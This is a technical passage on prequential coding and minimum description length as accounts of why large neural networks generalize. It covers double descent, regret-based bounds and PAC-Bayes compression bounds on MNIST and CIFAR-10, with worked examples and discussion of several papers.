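The method is prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". The sender and the receiver agree in advance on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender encodes a first block of labels as if all classes were equally likely. Both sides then train the same network on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident mistake takes many bits. Both sides retrain on all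 the labels sent so far, and the process repeats until no labels remain.

Suppose there are 800 images in ten classes:

| Images | Labels used for training | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.6 | 240 |

The message takes 1,012 bits, compared with 2,658 bits without a network. After decoding the last block, the receiver can train on all 800 labels with the agreed seed and obtain exactly the sender's final network. A two-part code would have sent that network's weights separately.

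The receiver does need the training program. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes that the program is at most as long as the source code and supporting libraries, and ignores this length because it differs so little between models. For example, doubling a network's width changes one number in the program.

For regular models and large samples, the prequential code and the other main MDL codes give the same penalty as BIC. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that deep networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions behind this result.

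### Code lengths for MNIST and CIFAR-10

Blier and Ollivier encoded the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, which take 199,000 bits under a uniform code. They sent the first 8 labels at the uniform rate and retrained the network each time the number of labels sent had doubled. With a network of eight convolutional layers, the code took 4,100 bits, or 2.1% of the uniform length. The network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly.

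BIC's penalty is half of log n per parameter, or 7.9 bits at this sample size, so 4,100 bits would cover about 500 parameters. If the filters had the usual size of 3 by 3, the convolutional layers alone had about 1.2 million parameters, and their penalty would be over 9 million bits. For CIFAR-10, the best network compressed the labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300 and reached 93.3% test accuracy.

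The choice of code made a large difference. Variational coding, an older method that describes each weight with a bell curve, needed about six times as many bits for MNIST and twice as many for CIFAR-10. It also favoured smaller networks, which predicted less well. Someone relying on it would have concluded that the networks that predict best cannot compress their data.

As with the evidence, heavy losses on the first examples can inflate the total code length. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 images, but it needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. Letting the sender switch between models as the data accumulate cut the total to 34,600 bits.

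### Double descent inside the sum

A prequential code adds up errors at every sample size, including those that put the model at its interpolation threshold. In the regression with 40 training examples, if the sender refits the minimum-norm solution after every example and assumes a fixed noise variance, the code length is a constant plus a multiple of the summed squared prediction errors.

| Features d | Expected sum of squared errors | Test error after 40 examples |
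|---|---|---|
| 13 | ∞ | 0.13 |
| 38 | ∞ | 2.18 |
| 42 | 28.5 | 2.27 |
| 45 | 27.7 | 0.70 |
| 55 | 29.2 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 37.9 | 0.85 |

With 13 features, the model predicts very well after 40 examples, but its earlier fits to 12, 13 and 14 examples have infinite expected error. Every model with 1 to 40 features has at least one such fit. With more than 40 features, the data run out before the model reaches its threshold. The expected code length is therefore infinite up to d = 40 and lowest at d = 45, far from the best model. A suitable ridge penalty would remove the infinities. Blier and Ollivier's training included dropout (randomly switching off units) and early stopping, which also regularize.

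If one of two models predicts better at every sample size, the sum must rank them in the same order as their final test errors. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, conjecture that this condition holds on average for well-tuned networks far beyond the interpolation threshold. They found no clear exception among the many architectures they trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Nearer the threshold, the conjecture would fail for unregularized regression. A model with 15 features has a lower expected error than one with 55 after 10 examples (0.60 versus 0.87), a higher error after 17 (1.27 versus 0.76), and a lower error again after 20 (0.38 versus 0.71).

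Bornschein and colleagues also varied network width and sample size together. Wider networks generally predicted better, even with about 2.3 ImageNet pictures per class, so their prequential codes should be shorter. Test error never spiked clearly at the threshold and had only small irregularities, which were most visible for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. The team had tuned the learning rate for each network and sample size and used held-out data to correct overconfident predictions, so these results do not show how code length changes when test error has a pronounced peak.

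### Regret as a measure of what the network learned

If the final network fits the example's 800 labels almost perfectly, it might encode them in 8 bits. The difference from the prequential length, here 1,004 bits, is the code's regret, measured against the final trained network rather than the best-fitting parameters used for NML. Blier and Ollivier interpret this difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the labels.

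Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, turn this interpretation into a theorem. Write X for the training inputs, Y for their labels and θ for the trained weights. Imagine keeping the inputs fixed, drawing new labels from their true distribution P and training again. The weights then vary, and a code matched to their distribution gives each outcome a length. Under a condition explained below, the expected regret R satisfies

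$$\mathbb{E}[R]\;\ge\; I(Y;\theta\mid X)+\mathbb{E}\big[D(P\,\|\,Q)\big].$$

The mutual information I is the number of bits of information the weights contain about the labels, given the inputs. If training is deterministic, I equals the average code length of the weights. Q is the distribution the prequential code uses, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence D is the number of extra bits the code needs because the sender has to learn P while encoding.

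The regret is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the final network assigns to the labels and the probability that Q assigns to them. Yang and colleagues assume that the final network's probability is at least the probability of the labels given the weights. Substituting this lower bound and applying Bayes' rule gives the two terms.

They call this assumption interpolation-genericity. It requires the network to fit its labels well and many different label sequences to lead to the same weights. It fails for networks that underfit and for networks whose weights nearly identify the labels they were trained on. Strictly speaking, it therefore fails for any procedure that always fits its labels exactly, because anyone with the inputs can use the trained network to compute the labels. This failure is harmless when the fit is close, because it weakens the inequality by at most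 the final network's code length, which is 8 bits in the example.

A bigger limitation is that the mutual information cannot distinguish between widths beyond the interpolation threshold. If every image determines its label, redrawing the labels changes nothing, so the mutual information is zero however much the network has learned. If some labels are random, any procedure that always fits its labels exactly stores all of that randomness in the weights, whatever the network's width. Differences in expected regret between these widths therefore come from the accumulated prediction errors.

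Yang and colleagues also use the regret to bound the number of errors on t test examples. For deterministic training, the bound never falls below t, so it cannot rule out a network that has no training errors but gets every test example wrong. The bound includes the choice of training examples in the message, and each possible split has a probability of one over the number of splits. A random split would put all t of the network's errors in the test set with that same probability.

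Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. They varied depth, batch size and strength of weight decay, with three settings for each, and trained each of the 27 combinations 20 times with different seeds and subsets. Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with both the gap between test and training loss and the gap in classification error. The best competing measure, which estimates mutual information from the network's layers and weights, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72, respectively.

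The CIFAR-100 experiment used 99 networks that differed in depth, strength of weight decay and dropout rate, and the correlations again exceeded 0.9. Three networks that badly underfitted had negative regret, so the theorem does not hold for them. Neither experiment varied width across the interpolation threshold, so they don't test whether regret follows the second descent.

### Is the agreement with test error built in?

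After the first block, every term in a prequential code is the network's loss on labels it has not yet seen. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) remark in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that these losses are in effect estimates of test loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network that encoded the last block, about 12% of the images, had trained on the other 88%, which makes this an ordinary validation test. If the final network fits its training labels, the generalization gap is nearly the test error and the regret is nearly the whole code length. The correlation between the two then mostly means that networks that predict well after training on part of the data also predict well after training on all of it. The competing measures do not use errors on unseen labels, so regret has an advantage in the comparison.

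The objection is correct about the correlation, but the code length is still meaningful. The receiver can recover all the labels from the message, and a network with over a million parameters was not guaranteed to make the message short. No code is likely to save more than a few bits on random labels, just as with fair coin tosses. The MNIST result therefore refutes the claim that a model with many parameters must have a long description. It does not explain why the network predicted unseen labels well, which is the question double descent raises.

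A stronger reply would use code lengths to predict something other than average error. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses them to predict which features a network relies on. Marty and colleagues altered MNIST so that a digit's colour and a watermark also carried information about the label. A rule that uses a complex feature takes more bits to describe but may save bits on every label. If it takes 500 more bits and saves 0.1 bits per label, the total code is shorter once there are more than 5,000 examples. They estimated such lengths with prequential codes and found that trained networks switched features in the predicted order as the amount of training data grew. This is evidence that the lengths capture something about how networks learn, but the experiment did not concern model size.

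One can also try to separate the code for the model from the code for the labels. Finzi and colleagues warn that regret is not a rigorous code length for the model, because subtracting one upper bound from another does not give an upper bound. Their alternative, requential coding, trains a "student" network on examples generated by a "teacher" network. The code length is roughly the divergence between the two networks' predictions, summed over training. The prequential and requential estimates correlated well across their datasets, although the prequential estimate was typically several times larger.

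In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the final network's loss on test data instead of training data. Memorized random labels then contribute almost nothing, since they do not help with new examples. The difference can be negative if training makes predictions worse. In the regression above, with squared errors in place of bits, the difference is about −62 with 42 features and +10 with 55. It therefore reflects the peak, but only because its definition includes the test error.

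### Bounds from compressed networks

Compressing the weights themselves avoids the circularity, because it requires no errors on unseen labels. The shorter the compressed network, the tighter the PAC-Bayes bound on its test error. In a simple version, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network that takes C bits has

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

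provided that the sender fixed the code before seeing the data.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, developed a way to make C very small. They start from random weights and train only within a random subspace, so a short list of coordinates determines the whole network. They round the coordinates to a few levels and give common levels shorter codes. The receiver can regenerate the starting weights and the subspace from a seed. Their best CIFAR-10 network used 3,500 coordinates and 7 levels, and took 1.2 kilobytes. By the simple formula, a code of this length adds about 26 percentage points to the training error. With a sharper formula, they bounded the test error at 58.2%, compared with an error of 90% for random guessing.

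A second bound for CIFAR-10 is much lower, at 16.6%, but explains less. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the images and measured complexity as the distance from that network. They got the best bound by leaving the network unchanged, so the bound is essentially a validation test on the remaining images. They argue that such bounds do not explain generalization.

They reproduced double descent in the bound "under select conditions". They trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, keeping the number of coordinates at 35,000. The bound fell, rose and fell again, much like the test error of ordinarily trained networks. Wilson cites this experiment to support his explanation of the second descent, which is that larger networks can be more compressible at a similar training loss. He suggests that flat regions of the loss, where weights need little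 precision, take up a growing share of the parameter space as networks get larger. Maddox and colleagues found lower effective dimensionality in wide networks, which supports this idea.

The experiment only partly supports the argument. With the number of coordinates fixed, the compressed size can change little, so the shape may come mainly from the training error of the compressed networks. Lotfi and colleagues do not report the two parts separately. The bound is also very loose at this size. At 2 bits per coordinate, the simple formula adds about 70 points to the training error. The bound also applies to the compressed networks, whereas the double descent in test error appeared in networks trained without compression.

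Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of a convolutional network from 4 to 192 on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, choosing the best number of coordinates for each width. The result went against Wilson's explanation. Wider networks shrank by a larger factor, but their total compressed size still grew slowly. The best bound came from a network with slightly more parameters than training images, and Lotfi and colleagues expect the double descent curve also to rise again at larger widths. They suggest that better compression methods might reverse this. Wilson points to later bounds that become tighter for larger models, but these do not test the second descent.

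In the same experiment, larger networks had shorter total code lengths when Lotfi and colleagues added the bits for the weights to the bits for the labels, as MDL prescribes. The shortest total was 8.6 kilobytes, compared with 20.3 for the raw labels. Blier and Ollivier's prequential code takes about 5.5 kilobytes for the same labels, so this method doesn't find the shortest possible description.

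Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, question whether a tight bound of this kind explains anything. They found that its complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew, so much of the bound's behaviour comes from the training error of the compressed network. They had more success with a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data, which they estimated with a Gaussian process. This bound tracked both the difficulty of the dataset and the improvement with more data. But it does not depend on the optimizer, so it cannot reflect differences between training procedures, such as those that make the double descent peak appear or disappear.
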